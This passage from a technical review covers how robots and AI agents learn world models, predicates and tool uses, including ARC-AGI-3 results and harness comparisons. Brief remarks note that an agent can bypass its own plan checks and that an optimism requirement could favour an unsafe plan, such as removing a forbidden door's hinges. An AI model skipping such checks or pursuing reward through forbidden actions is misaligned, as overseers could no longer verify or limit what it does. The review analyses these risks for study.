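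The last row shows that recognizing impossible tasks proves little by itself. After random exploration, the robot knew too little to find plans for most tasks, possible or not.

The simulator's predicates describe every state unambiguously, and the planner had their true values. It still tried to take objects from the bottom of stacks, because no predicate expressed that an object had nothing on top. The operators' preconditions could not express this either, because they cannot state that no object x lies on the item. Predicates that distinguish every state can therefore still be insufficient for the kind of preconditions a planner uses.

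On a Franka robot arm with five skills, such as pouring and wiping, the system solved 76.7% of problems in the settings where it had learned, compared with 66.7% for the expert's operators. On a two-armed robot that opens a jar and spreads peanut butter, the system overtook all comparison methods within five rounds of learning.

Side effects meet neither condition for inventing a predicate. If the arm knocks over a cup but still completes the stack, nothing contradicts the model, so the robot never gets a predicate for the cup.

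### Changes that continue without the robot

*SkillWrapper* attributes every change to the skill the robot has just used. But water on a burner keeps heating while the robot does something else. HYDRA's designers wrote such processes into its model by hand. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, built a system that learns them. In simplified form, a process for boiling water could look like this:

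```
heat(jug, burner)
  starts when:       filled(jug), on(jug, burner), lit(burner)
  must stay true:    on(jug, burner), lit(burner)
  adds after delay:  boiling(jug)
```

The system also learns a probability distribution over the delay. The planner can take other actions in the meantime or wait until a fact changes.

The robot starts with its own actions, some basic predicates, and one or two demonstrations. It then plans and attempts training tasks, and revises its model after each round. In one example, its first plan spills water, and after learning from this it makes a plan that works. A language model proposes new predicates, which are short Python functions that query a vision-language model about the camera image. The system then cuts its recordings into clips that end when a fact changes and groups them by what changed. For each group C, the language model suggests a few possible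 processes L, and the system chooses the one with the highest value of

p(C | L) · p(L)

The first factor measures how well the process explains the clips, and the second favours short descriptions. Without the language model's suggestions, a single process can have as many as 2⁵⁰ possible conditions.

Liang and colleagues tested the system in five simulated environments: making coffee, watering plants, boiling water, toppling dominoes, and blowing a ball through a maze with fans. On 50 new tasks per environment, with more objects and more complex goals than in training, it solved nearly all tasks in the coffee, domino and fan environments and over 80% of the others. A reinforcement learning method did not reach a high success rate even with 1,000 times as many interactions. A vision-language model that planned directly did well at making coffee after seeing demonstrations, but much worse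 in the other environments. A method that learns only ordinary operators also struggled, although the researchers gave it all the predicates it needed. Timing was essential, since a hand-written model with the same delay for every process solved almost nothing.

In the boiling task, water spills if the tap runs with no jug under it or with a full jug under it. The system learned only the first condition, so a planner using this model would predict that no water spills when a full jug sits under a running tap.

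### Learning predicates from failures

ReSYNC, the system that Li and colleagues tested on the brick tower, learns new skills and new predicates together. A person arranges the training tasks in stages that cause particular failures. When the robot fails to grasp a hammer in a closed drawer, for example, ReSYNC uses reinforcement learning to find a movement that lets the planner complete the task. The robot can then pull the drawer open, but it has no predicate that the planner can use to decide when to do so.

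The robot's first experiences could equally mean that pulling makes the drawer open or that it produces the more specific condition "hammer in open drawer". Only the first explanation helps with putting another object into the drawer. ReSYNC therefore creates more situations in its simulator, such as an open, empty drawer near a different object. Leaving out this extra data in the first training stage reduced performance by 10 to 36%.

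ReSYNC builds on IVNTR, the method of *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025), to find the predicate itself. IVNTR guesses which skills make a predicate true, which make it false and which leave it unchanged. It then trains a neural network to detect a property that follows this pattern, and selects among the resulting predicates by estimated planning time, as Silver and colleagues did.

Li and colleagues gave the comparison methods the same recovery skills, so the differences depend largely on how each method decides when to use them. These are success rates on new tasks in two of the four simulated domains:

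| Domain | ReSYNC | Recovery only after a failure | GPT-5.4 as planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport over ice, after stage 1 | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Transport over ice and mud, after stage 2 | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Hammer in a drawer, after stage 1 | 96% | 1% | 29% |
| Hammer in a cluttered drawer, after stage 2 | 72% | 14% | 25% |

A neural network trained on ReSYNC's data scored 48%, higher than either comparison method in the last row. On average, ReSYNC solved 70% of new tasks across all four domains. It needed about 22 times fewer training episodes than a method that learned a new skill for every new failure. On the physical robot, a UR7e arm, ReSYNC did about as well as the reactive method on tasks like those in training and better on new ones.

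### Proposals from a language model or from data

IVNTR's search for patterns is slow because M skills allow up to 3ᴹ patterns, or 6,561 for eight skills. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents UniPred, which proposes patterns with a language model and tests them against demonstrations.

UniPred trains a classifier for a predicate using a language model's guesses about how each action changes it. For example, a predicate for an empty hand becomes false when the robot picks something up, becomes true when it places the object, and stays the same when it pushes a box. If the language model wrongly guesses that pushing makes the predicate true, a demonstration where the robot places a toy and then pushes the box produces a contradiction. The predicate must be true after placing but false before pushing, and these are the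 same moment. No classifier can satisfy both requirements, so the training error stays high. UniPred returns this error to the language model, which makes another guess.

In three simulated domains, UniPred matched or exceeded IVNTR's success rate on new tasks and learned three to four times as fast:

| Domain | UniPred | IVNTR | Learning time, UniPred | Learning time, IVNTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
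| Satellites | 95.2% | 94.0% | 20 min | 85 min |
| Blocks | 81.6% | 73.2% | 68 min | 216 min |
| Tools | 100% | 100% | 196 min | 753 min |

Success fell to 63.6% when the language model wrote the whole planning domain for the blocks by itself. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, so a current model would probably score higher. Still, the language model mainly adds speed here, since IVNTR reaches similar accuracy from data alone.

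UniPred can also use conditions such as "no toy is on the table", which must hold before the robot wipes the table. Removing a toy makes this true only if it is the last one, so UniPred has the planner calculate the condition from the basic facts after each step. When IVNTR was given the same feature, it solved 90% of new table-cleaning tasks from real images, close to UniPred's 92%.

### When the vocabulary can change

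None of these systems adds a predicate in the middle of a test task:

| System | Evidence for new predicates | When the vocabulary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | Demonstrations | Only in training, before the robot gets new tasks |
| *SkillWrapper* | The robot's own exploration, without set tasks | Between rounds of exploration |
| *ExoPredicator* | Demonstrations and attempts at training tasks | Between rounds of training tasks |
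| ReSYNC | Failures in simulated training tasks | Between training stages |
| UniPred | Demonstrations | Only in training, before the robot gets new tasks |

A robot that encounters its first lock during a test task has to rely on its existing predicates. *SkillWrapper* comes closest to learning new predicates during a task, because it works with images from a real robot and needs no simulator. But it needs at least one successful execution of the skill, and a robot that has encountered only locked doors has no successful attempt to compare with its failures.

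### Wrong classifiers and misleading names

The planner treats every fact as certain, so a new predicate is useful only if its classifier is accurate. On the Franka arm, *SkillWrapper*'s classifiers were right 86.7% of the time on average. The classifiers for four of the six predicates were always right, but those for gripper_empty and holding were right only 60% of the time. These two tended to fail on the same images, so the robot had a fully correct description of only about 60% of the images. Their errors caused all the planning failures and came from a sponge whose colour was probably too close to the background. If the robot is holding the sponge but its gripper is classified as empty, the planner will plan as if the robot can pick something up.

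Wang and colleagues found that a system with the right predicates can still fail often if it misjudges which facts hold. They gave another system, Pix2Pred, a correct set of predicates but let GPT-4o judge the facts from images. It solved 33.3% of new table-cleaning tasks and 18% of new tasks that involved retrieving objects from clutter. When the researchers also supplied some of the correct facts, these figures rose to 73.3% and 87.3%. UniPred, which trains its classifiers on demonstrations, reached 92% and 98%. In tests with a physical arm, its remaining failures came mainly from misjudged facts in unfamiliar situations.

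A classifier can also become inaccurate later. In ReSYNC, a newly learned skill for pushing a block may nudge a nearby drawer into a position that the IsOpen classifier was not trained on. The system therefore retrains its old classifiers before adding new predicates. When Li and colleagues left out this step, success on new tasks in a block-stacking domain fell from 84% to 47%.

Readable names make such errors easy to overlook. *SkillWrapper*'s predicates have clear definitions in English, but GPT-5 applies them to what it recognizes in the image. When the researchers replaced the objects with new ones, the accuracy of stacked_on fell to 73.3%, and they suggest that GPT-5 can mistake a very small plate for a saucer. A neural classifier like ReSYNC's has no definition in words. People may call it IsOpen because it was right in the cases they checked, although it actually detects a hammer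 in an open drawer. A newly invented predicate has no list of correct answers, so the *SkillWrapper* researchers had to compare GPT-5's judgments with the images by hand.

Rules that people write in the robot's vocabulary depend on the classifiers that define its terms. If a laboratory's owner requires isopen(lab_door) to stay false, the planner relies on the isopen classifier to determine whether the door is open. Retraining that classifier can change which situations the rule covers without changing the rule's wording.

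## Agents that write and rewrite their world model as code, 2024 to 2026

A robot with a camera needs a classifier for every predicate it invents, but an agent in a computer game can often read the exact state, so a language model can write the entire world model as a program. To test whether doors have locks, the agent can add a lock variable and a few lines of code that use it. It can then run the program, compare the results with its past observations, and edit the code where they differ.

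An agent could also ask a language model directly to predict what each action will do. But planning may require thousands of predictions, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, notes that calling a language model for each one is very slow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with having the language model build a simulation in code, which the planner then only has to run. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can also inspect and test the program separately from the language model that wrote it.

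### Programs that must leave a route to reward

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent that writes its world model in Python while it explores. The program predicts the next state and the reward for any action, and it has to meet two requirements:

1. *Fit.* For every step the agent has recorded, the program must return the state and reward that the agent observed.
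2. *Optimism.* According to the program, some sequence of actions must lead to a reward. A planner checks this by searching for one.

If the program fails either requirement, the language model rewrites it. Suppose a robot outside the locked store room can pull the door, walk forward, take the key off its hook, and turn its gripper at the lock. It has pulled once, and the door did not move. Its program could look like this:

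```
def step(state, action):
    new = dict(state)
    if action == "pull" and not state["locked"]:
        new["open"] = True
    if action == "walk" and state["open"]:
        new["in_store"] = True
    reward = 1 if new["in_store"] else 0
    return new, reward
```

The program correctly predicts the failed pull. But no line ever sets "locked" to false, so no sequence of actions leads to a reward and the program fails the second requirement. The language model might therefore add a guess:

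```
    if action == "turn":
        new["locked"] = False
```

The robot has never turned its gripper at the lock, so its records neither support nor contradict this guess. The planner now returns "turn, pull, walk". The robot tries it with an empty gripper, and the door stays locked. This observation contradicts the guess, so the program no longer meets the first requirement. The language model might next write a program in which turning works only with the key in the gripper and taking the key puts it there, so that the next plan begins with taking the key.

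Without the second requirement, the agent could indefinitely keep the first program, which fits every observation but gives the robot no reason to touch the key. Hwang and Won's agents had a similar problem when they trusted a repair that wrongly predicted failure. Optimism makes the agent fill gaps in its knowledge with guesses worth testing.

If the goal is impossible, no correct program can meet the second requirement, so the language model has to keep writing false ones and the agent keeps testing them. The requirement also favours any guess that leads to a reward, even an unsafe one. At the laboratory with the forbidden door, for example, a program that lets the robot remove the hinges would meet the requirement.

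Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder in grid worlds and on task planning. It needed fewer interactions than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that consult a language model as they act. It could also transfer its knowledge to a new environment by editing the code of its world model.

Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, developed a similar method at the same time for agents that already have a description of the environment and some recorded attempts. They measure a program's accuracy on N recorded steps as

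A = (1/N) · Σᵢ (nextᵢ + rewardᵢ + endᵢ) / 3

The three terms cover the next state, the reward, and whether the attempt ends. Each is 1 if the program's prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Accuracy can be high even when a planner could hardly rely on the program. For example, a program that gets the next state wrong in 30 of 100 steps but the other two right every time has an accuracy of 0.9.

The search for an accurate program explores a tree in which each node is a program. It favours branches with high accuracy but also tries those it has explored little. At each step, the language model generates new code from the first lines of an existing program, improves a program using one of its wrong predictions, or fixes a program that crashes. A crashing program would normally score zero, but the search allows up to three attempts to fix it because its logic may be sound.

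The method matched or outperformed WorldCoder on 18 environments, using only ten recorded attempts for most of them. Running the finished programs was 10,000 to a million times faster than calling a language model for each prediction. But Dainese and colleagues assume a deterministic, fully observable environment and a detailed description of its rules. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such description and must choose for itself what to try.

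### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games that test this ability. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few available actions, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later ones often add to the rules. At least two people without special training solved every game. The Decoder reported at the launch that every leading AI model scored below 1%.

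The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, compared with people playing for the first time. Actions used for experiments therefore count against the agent, but thinking and running its own code do not. An agent that tries every action in every situation may eventually complete a level but will score poorly.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, examined 160 recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 playing the games. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the games the foundation holds back for testing. The foundation had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person checked the findings. Three kinds of failure came up repeatedly.

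The most common failure was observing an effect correctly without working out the rule behind it. In one game, Opus 4.7 could rotate a bucket by its fourth action and pour paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two to aim the bucket correctly and reproduce the target picture.

The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Pong, and so wasted actions on objects that did not behave as expected. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as Breakout.

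In other cases, a model completed a level without understanding why its actions worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing, but Opus kept building on its false theory and never recovered.

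Opus 4.7 tended to settle too quickly on a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often described the right one but did not commit to it. In a game about mirrored movement, for example, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi.

### Write, replay, simplify, act

Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at the company SingularityNET, tried to address such failures by having the agent write down its theory as code and test it. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can edit files and run programs. The agent receives empty templates for a world model and a planner, and then works in a loop:

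1. *Write.* It writes Python code that predicts how each action changes the game.
2. *Replay.* A checking program feeds all past actions into the code and compares every predicted screen with the recorded one.
3. *Fix.* The agent edits the code until the mismatches are gone.
4. *Simplify.* A simple control program asks it to replace special cases with general rules. If the code has separate rules for a red block and a blue block that move alike, one rule for blocks should replace them.
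5. *Plan.* The agent searches in its own program for a sequence of actions that completes the level.
6. *Act.* Another program carries out the plan one action at a time. After each action it compares the real screen with the prediction, and at the first difference it cancels the rest of the plan and saves the mismatch.

The agent then returns to the third step with the new evidence. The sixth step resembles what PLANEX did for Shakey, but PLANEX checked only the facts that the rest of its plan needed. Rodionov's program compares the whole screen, so an unexpected change in a corner also stops the plan. The agent can bypass this check by sending actions to the game directly.

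Rodionov ran the agent once on each of the 25 public games, after closing loopholes that had let earlier versions obtain outside information. With GPT-5.5, it completed all levels of 15 games and scored 58.12% on average. With the older GPT-5.4, it completed eight games and scored 41.29%. Technical problems such as usage limits ended seven of the GPT-5.5 agent's ten unfinished games, so it might have completed more.

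The score heavily penalizes wasted actions. The GPT-5.5 agent completed all eight levels of one game in 307 actions and scored 100%. In another game, it completed seven of eight levels but took 3,496 actions and scored 11.26%.

They were also erratic. In one game, GPT-5.5 used 1,586 actions without completing a level, while the weaker GPT-5.4 completed four. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong program too early and keeps refining it. He suggests keeping several world models at once, as Hwang and Won's agent does with repairs, or choosing actions that could prove the current program wrong.

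### Does the world model have to be code?

The agent combined several ideas, so its score did not show which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated them by comparing four variants in June and July:

- *Text* has to keep a written description of the game's rules.
- *Code* must also maintain a program that simulates the game, and a planner.
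- *Code with simplification* additionally receives regular requests to make the program simpler and more general.
- *Code with simplification and checks* also has to reproduce all recorded screens exactly. It receives templates and ready-made checking programs.

All four variants are the same coding agent, which can save files, use a shell and run Python. The text variant can still write short scripts, so the comparison tests whether *requiring* a lasting program helps. Each variant played the 25 public games once with each of two language models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average score, with the number of unsolved levels out of 183 in brackets.

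| Language model and effort | Text | Code | Code with simplification | Code with simplification and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

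The choice of language model and effort affected the score more than the choice of variant. The average score across the four variants rose from 34.36 in the first row to 72.52 in the last, while the best and worst variants within a row differed by 5 to 14.5 points.

Requiring code did not reliably raise scores. With GPT-5.5, the code variant scored lower than text at both effort levels, perhaps because maintaining a simulator used reasoning that could have gone to playing the game. Simplification raised the score above that of plain code in three of the four settings but lowered it in the weakest. Reorganizing a half-correct program may damage it when the model has not yet worked out how the game works.

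The variant with checks came first in all four settings, though once by only 0.62 points. If the four variants were equally good and their scores varied independently, the chance of this one ranking first in all four would be 1 in 256, so the advantage is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because a single game can shift the average by several points. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the variant with checks got stuck in one game and scored 4.76, while the text variant scored 90.56 and the simplification variant 100. A score of 100 in that game would have raised the average of the variant with checks by 3.8 points, more than its lead over either of those two.

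The checks may not explain all of the improvement, since this variant also received templates and helper programs, and Rodionov did not test checks without simplification. The variant also cost more, using 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text variant, weighted by price.

He then tested an updated version of the text variant and the one with checks on GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger language model:

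| Effort | Variant | Score | Unsolved levels | Actions in all games | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high | Text | 92.34 | 5 | not reported | 32 million |
| Extra high | With checks | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 million |
| Maximum | Text | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 million |
| Maximum | With checks | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 million |

At maximum effort, the text variant completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. A strong enough language model could therefore finish these games without a required program, simplification requests or replay checks. The checks still saved actions, which matters where actions are costly or risky. However, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the games became public, so the model may have seen material about them in training.

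### What a passed replay test shows

The replay test covers every attempt from the first level to the current one. The program must reproduce each settled screen of 64 by 64 cells exactly and predict when a level ends in success or failure. This test is stricter than HYDRA's, which allowed prediction errors up to a threshold. It suits games without chance events, where any mismatch means the program is wrong, but even a correct program would fail it with a noisy sensor.

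A passed test proves only that the program agrees with the record. In an invented game, suppose the agent has opened a red door with a red key and a blue door with a blue key. All three of these programs pass:

| Program | Replay test | Prediction for the red key at the blue door |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up past results in a stored list | passes | none |
| Any key opens any door | passes | opens |
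| A key opens only doors of its own colour | passes | stays shut |

Nothing in the first program applies to a new situation. Asking the agent to simplify should eliminate it, but the simplest of the three rules, that any key opens any door, may be false. Only trying the red key on the blue door can decide between that rule and the remaining one. An agent that always has the matching key may never try this, and its program will continue to pass until a later level depends on the difference. Opus 4.7's teleporting theory lasted through the first level of its game for much the same reason.

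Carrying out a plan one action at a time is a better test, because the program has to predict each screen before the agent sees it. But it covers only situations on the planned route, and it reveals a wrong prediction only after the agent has acted. In a game, the agent loses some points or has to restart, but in the real world an accident could be the first sign that a prediction was wrong.

Exact comparison can also lead the agent to work on details that don't affect the game, such as a decorative pattern. Rodionov's templates therefore let the agent override parts of the picture it cannot explain. The checking program reports each override as a warning, so the gap in the model stays visible. The agent is responsible for running the checks, and the control program does not force it to.

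### Keeping the world model between actions

ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a language model to the games, originally gave the model no tools. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness also discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each action.

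OpenAI changed two settings to retain the reasoning and summarize old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. When run at the same effort level in Rodionov's text variant, which also had files, a shell and Python, it scored 95.97 on these games. An agent can revise a world model only if it still has the model when new evidence arrives, and here keeping the model made far more difference than whether it was text or code.

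According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. It has since published results for two harnesses, the standard one and a provider adapter. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says the standard harness carries forward notes the model has chosen to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and summarizes long conversations.

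ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that Astra's best scores on the games kept back for testing were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

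Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. Together with the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, they show how quickly the benchmark fell:

| Model | Release or test, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leading models | March | below 1% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
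| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

These agents succeeded without being required to write a simulator. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models of its own accord. It wrote the rules in logical form and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested.

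But the adapter makes such a world model harder to examine. It preserves the model's reasoning in a form that ARC Prize calls opaque, whereas anyone can read a text file or run a Python program. To learn what the agent will do next or which of its beliefs have changed, a person may have to rely on whatever notes the agent writes.

Agents in the foundation's public competition keep more of their knowledge in readable form. They have to run offline on limited hardware, so they use smaller language models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its theories with short series of actions and stores confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts in files. Its record of theories that the evidence has ruled out could help guard against the fault that Rodionov suspected in his agent. The agent scored 75.56 on the competition's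 public leaderboard. The winning entry, by Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in the final results, and according to Faisal the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

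## Language models that find new uses for objects and make tools, 2023 to 2026

The agents in ARC-AGI-3 had to work out what a fixed set of actions does. A language model can also write new actions for itself as programs, or propose using an object for something other than its intended purpose. Either way, the agent has to be right about how things work, which it may know from its training text or have to find out by trying.

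### Storing new skills as programs

An early example is the Minecraft agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Voyager adds to its own abilities in a loop:

1. *Propose.* GPT-4 suggests a task that suits the agent's surroundings and present abilities.
2. *Write.* GPT-4 writes a program for the task. It can call basic control functions, such as one for mining a block, and up to five relevant skills from a library.
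3. *Run.* The program runs in the game, and GPT-4 receives any error messages and reports, for example that two planks are missing.
4. *Check.* A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task, and if not, suggests a correction. After four failed rounds the agent turns to another task.
5. *Store.* A successful program goes into the library with a description, so that the agent can find it again by meaning.

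Each stored program is a new executor, and its description serves as a rough operator that doesn't list exact preconditions and effects. The library lets the agent carry out long behaviours in fewer steps, although a long enough program of basic functions could do the same things. Suppose there are 10 basic functions and a task takes 12 calls. A blind search would have 10¹² possible sequences to consider. If three stored skills cover four calls each, the task takes three steps chosen from 13 actions, which leaves 2,197 sequences. GPT-4 doesn't search blindly, but the stored skills also reduce the number of steps it has to get right.

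Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. Its progress levelled off without the library. In a new world, it solved all four test tasks with the library in an average of 18 to 21 rounds, compared with 26 to 36 without it. Removing the check had an even larger effect, cutting the number of items by 73%. A faulty program that passes the check affects every later program that calls it, which is more serious outside a game.

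GPT-4 already had extensive information about Minecraft, so Voyager had little to discover about what objects are for. Some of that information was wrong, so GPT-4 proposed making a copper sword, which the game did not have, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel.

### Choosing an object for an unusual job

*Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models* (Nair, Gizzi and Sinapov, 2024) describes a robot that has to move beans from a jar to a cooker. Its scooping operator requires an object that can contain things. The robot has only a glass, and its model records this property for spoons but not for glasses. To solve the task, the robot needs one new fact, that a glass can contain things. Adding this fact is a much smaller change than inventing a predicate or an operator, both of which already exist here.

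The hard part of finding a new use for an object is picking out the right fact among thousands. Nair and colleagues showed older vision-language models four objects and asked them to choose a substitute for a tool, such as a saucepan for a hammer. Most models recognized the actual tool in over 90% of cases but did poorly on substitutes. Describing the shape the tool needed to have generally helped, while describing the task mostly made results worse.

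*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, May 2026) tested this ability on a larger scale. GPT-5.2 built its knowledge base of about 3,800 household objects, divided into 26,000 parts. For each part, it lists properties, such as material and rigidity, and possible uses, which total 157,000. It also lists the conditions for each use. Glass can cut, for example, but only a softer material, and someone may have to break the glass first. Such conditions matter because an affordance depends on the situation as well as the object. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can pick up a block when its hand is beside it, but not from across the room.

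Qian and colleagues created 14,000 tasks by working backwards. They chose a use, had GPT-5.2 write a situation that calls for it, and removed other objects that would do the job better. The model under test sees the situation and the properties of every object, and has to name the right object, the right part and how to use it. If a sealed box needs opening, for instance, the answer might be the tip of a key. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then graded the explanations from 1 to 5, but only where the object and part were both right:

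| Model | Right object | Right object and part | Correctness of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 2.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 3.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 3.05 |
| Average of ten models | 51.5% | 19.1% | 3.03 |

Qwen3-32B chose best but explained poorly, while GPT-5.2 did the opposite. On average, the models scored higher for proposing a feasible action (3.59) than for basing it on the part's actual properties (3.20). Rare uses were hardest. Objects with similar uses made a task easier, perhaps because they gave the models clues about what to look for.

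All the models did worse when they had to ask for each object's description. GPT-5.2 fell from 14.2% to 8.3% on a sample of the tasks, and inspected an average of only 2.6 objects. When it got both the object and the part wrong, it had inspected the right object only 8.3% of the time.

These scores measure agreement with GPT-5.2's annotations, and nobody tried the uses on real objects. GPT-5.2 itself scored only 18.2% on tasks and answers it had written. This may be because listing uses for a given object is easier than finding an object for a given use, or because some answers are arbitrary. The judge rated the official answer above the models' wrong ones over 95% of the time, but it was given the reasons for the official answer.

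### A new word for stairs

A robot may also lack the word for a use. Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, present A4D, a system that adds such words when those in its memory do not seem to fit. It builds on CLIP, a neural network that represents images and text as points in the same space. For each affordance, A4D draws a line from the point for its opposite, z₀, to the point for the affordance, z₁. The position of an image z along this line is

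λ = (z − z₀) · (z₁ − z₀) / ‖z₁ − z₀‖²

A4D classifies the object as having the affordance if λ is above 0.5. In a two-dimensional example, suppose "immovable" lies at (0, 0), "movable" at (4, 3) and the image of a cart at (2, 3). Then λ = 17/25 = 0.68, so the cart counts as movable. A4D also converts λ into a probability. If that probability is 0.7 and the designer tolerates a 10% risk of error, the answer is uncertain, because 0.7 lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

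In one demonstration, a robot has to climb stairs, but A4D has only the affordances "supportable", "graspable" and "movable", and its estimates for all three are uncertain, so it queries a vision-language model for more. The model returns "traversable" and labels the objects in view, and the planner selects the stairs.

| Test images | A4D | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Known affordances, known kinds of object | 94.2% | 78.9% |
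| Known affordances, new kinds of object | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| New affordances, known kinds of object | 60.8% | 85.4% |
| New affordances, new kinds of object | 60.5% | 82.5% |

A4D is over 100 times as fast as GPT-5.4, but much less accurate on new affordances until it has examples. In a separate test, 16 correctly labelled images raised its accuracy on a new affordance from about 70% to over 92%. GPT-5.4's own labels are wrong about 15% of the time. After three rounds of training A4D on full sets of examples for new affordances, its accuracy on the original ones fell from 98.5% to 57.9%. Training on a few examples at a time greatly reduced this loss.

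Uncertainty is an imperfect sign that a word for an affordance is missing. If A4D were confident that the stairs cannot be moved, grasped or used as a support, it would not look for another affordance. The vision-language model is also prompted to judge affordances for a robot such as a four-legged walker without an arm, or a robot arm with a gripper, although only the walker can traverse stairs. Grouping these robots together overlooks Gibson's point that an affordance depends on who is acting. A4D also cannot correct itself when a use fails, because its lines stay fixed after training.

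### Testing a tool before the robot acts

A correct description of how to use a tool can still fail because it omits where the tool must touch the object, at what angle and with how much force. In *A²-VLA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example from November 2026 in which a robot has to lift a keyring off a peg with an unfamiliar hook. "Put the hook through the ring and lift" is the right idea, but in the first simulated test, the chosen part of the hook didn't enter the ring. In the second, it did, but the hook tilted forward and the ring slid off. The third attempt worked with a flat or slightly hollow part near the tip that stayed almost level throughout the lift.

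A²-VLA combines an agent based on GPT-6 Astra with π₀.₅, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. People first demonstrate each task with 5 to 12 tools. When the robot receives a new tool, the agent does the following:

1. It reconstructs the tool in simulation from images with depth information.
2. It selects the part that should do the work, along with that part's position and direction.
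3. It adapts a demonstrated movement so that this part follows the same path, and runs the movement in simulation.
4. If the attempt fails, it uses the simulated contacts and images to revise its choice, and tries again.
5. It gives the result to π₀.₅ as twelve numbers, and the real robot acts.

In simulation, this process succeeded in 86.1% of attempts with unfamiliar tools, compared with 37.8% when GPT-6 Astra predicted the part and direction directly. The success rates on the real robot, averaged over three tasks, were much lower:

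| Method | Demonstrated tools | Unfamiliar tools |
|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ alone | 22.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra controls the arm directly | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| A²-VLA without revision in simulation | 35.3% | 22.0% |
| A²-VLA | 46.0% | 35.3% |
| A person supplies the part and direction | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Revision in simulation raised the number of successes with unfamiliar tools from 33 to 53 out of 150. Even when a person told the robot which part to use and how (last row), it failed more than half the time, because π₀.₅ did not always carry out a correct idea. A simulation can also be wrong about properties such as friction or weight, and only a real attempt would reveal the error.

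The action (hooking, cutting or lifting) was already decided, and only the tool was new to the robot. Zhou and colleagues note that a robot cannot find some uses of a new tool by adapting an old movement.

### Making a tool or doing without

An agent may be able to make a useful tool and never do so. In July 2026, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, separated the steps involved. They named their test after the site of the first documented human tool use. Its four main quantities are:

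- *Curiosity*, C: the probability that the agent obtains the parts for the tool.
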